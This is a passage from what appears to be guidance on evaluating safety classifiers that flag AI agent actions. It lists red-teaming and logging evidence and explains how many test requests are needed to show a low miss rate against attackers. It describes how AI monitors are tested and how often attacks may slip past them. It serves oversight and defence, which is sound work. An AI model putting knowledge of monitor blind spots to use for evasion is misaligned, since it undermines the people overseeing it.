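6. A red-teaming report with details of the testers and their access. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using both people and AI systems, with AI attackers only where they can't harm critical systems.
7. A record of what the agent had already done when each flag arrived.
8. A commitment to repeat the tests whenever the main model, the classifier, the definition, the threshold or the set of tools changes.

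The required recall depends on how many serious attempts the operator expects and how many successes it can tolerate. If it expects 100 attempts a year and will accept one success in ten years, the miss rate must be 0.1% or lower. As with false positives, showing this takes about 3,000 test requests without a miss, and the requests must resemble what real attackers send. A vendor that has tested 300 requests and missed none has shown only that the miss rate is probably below 1%, which could still mean one success every year.
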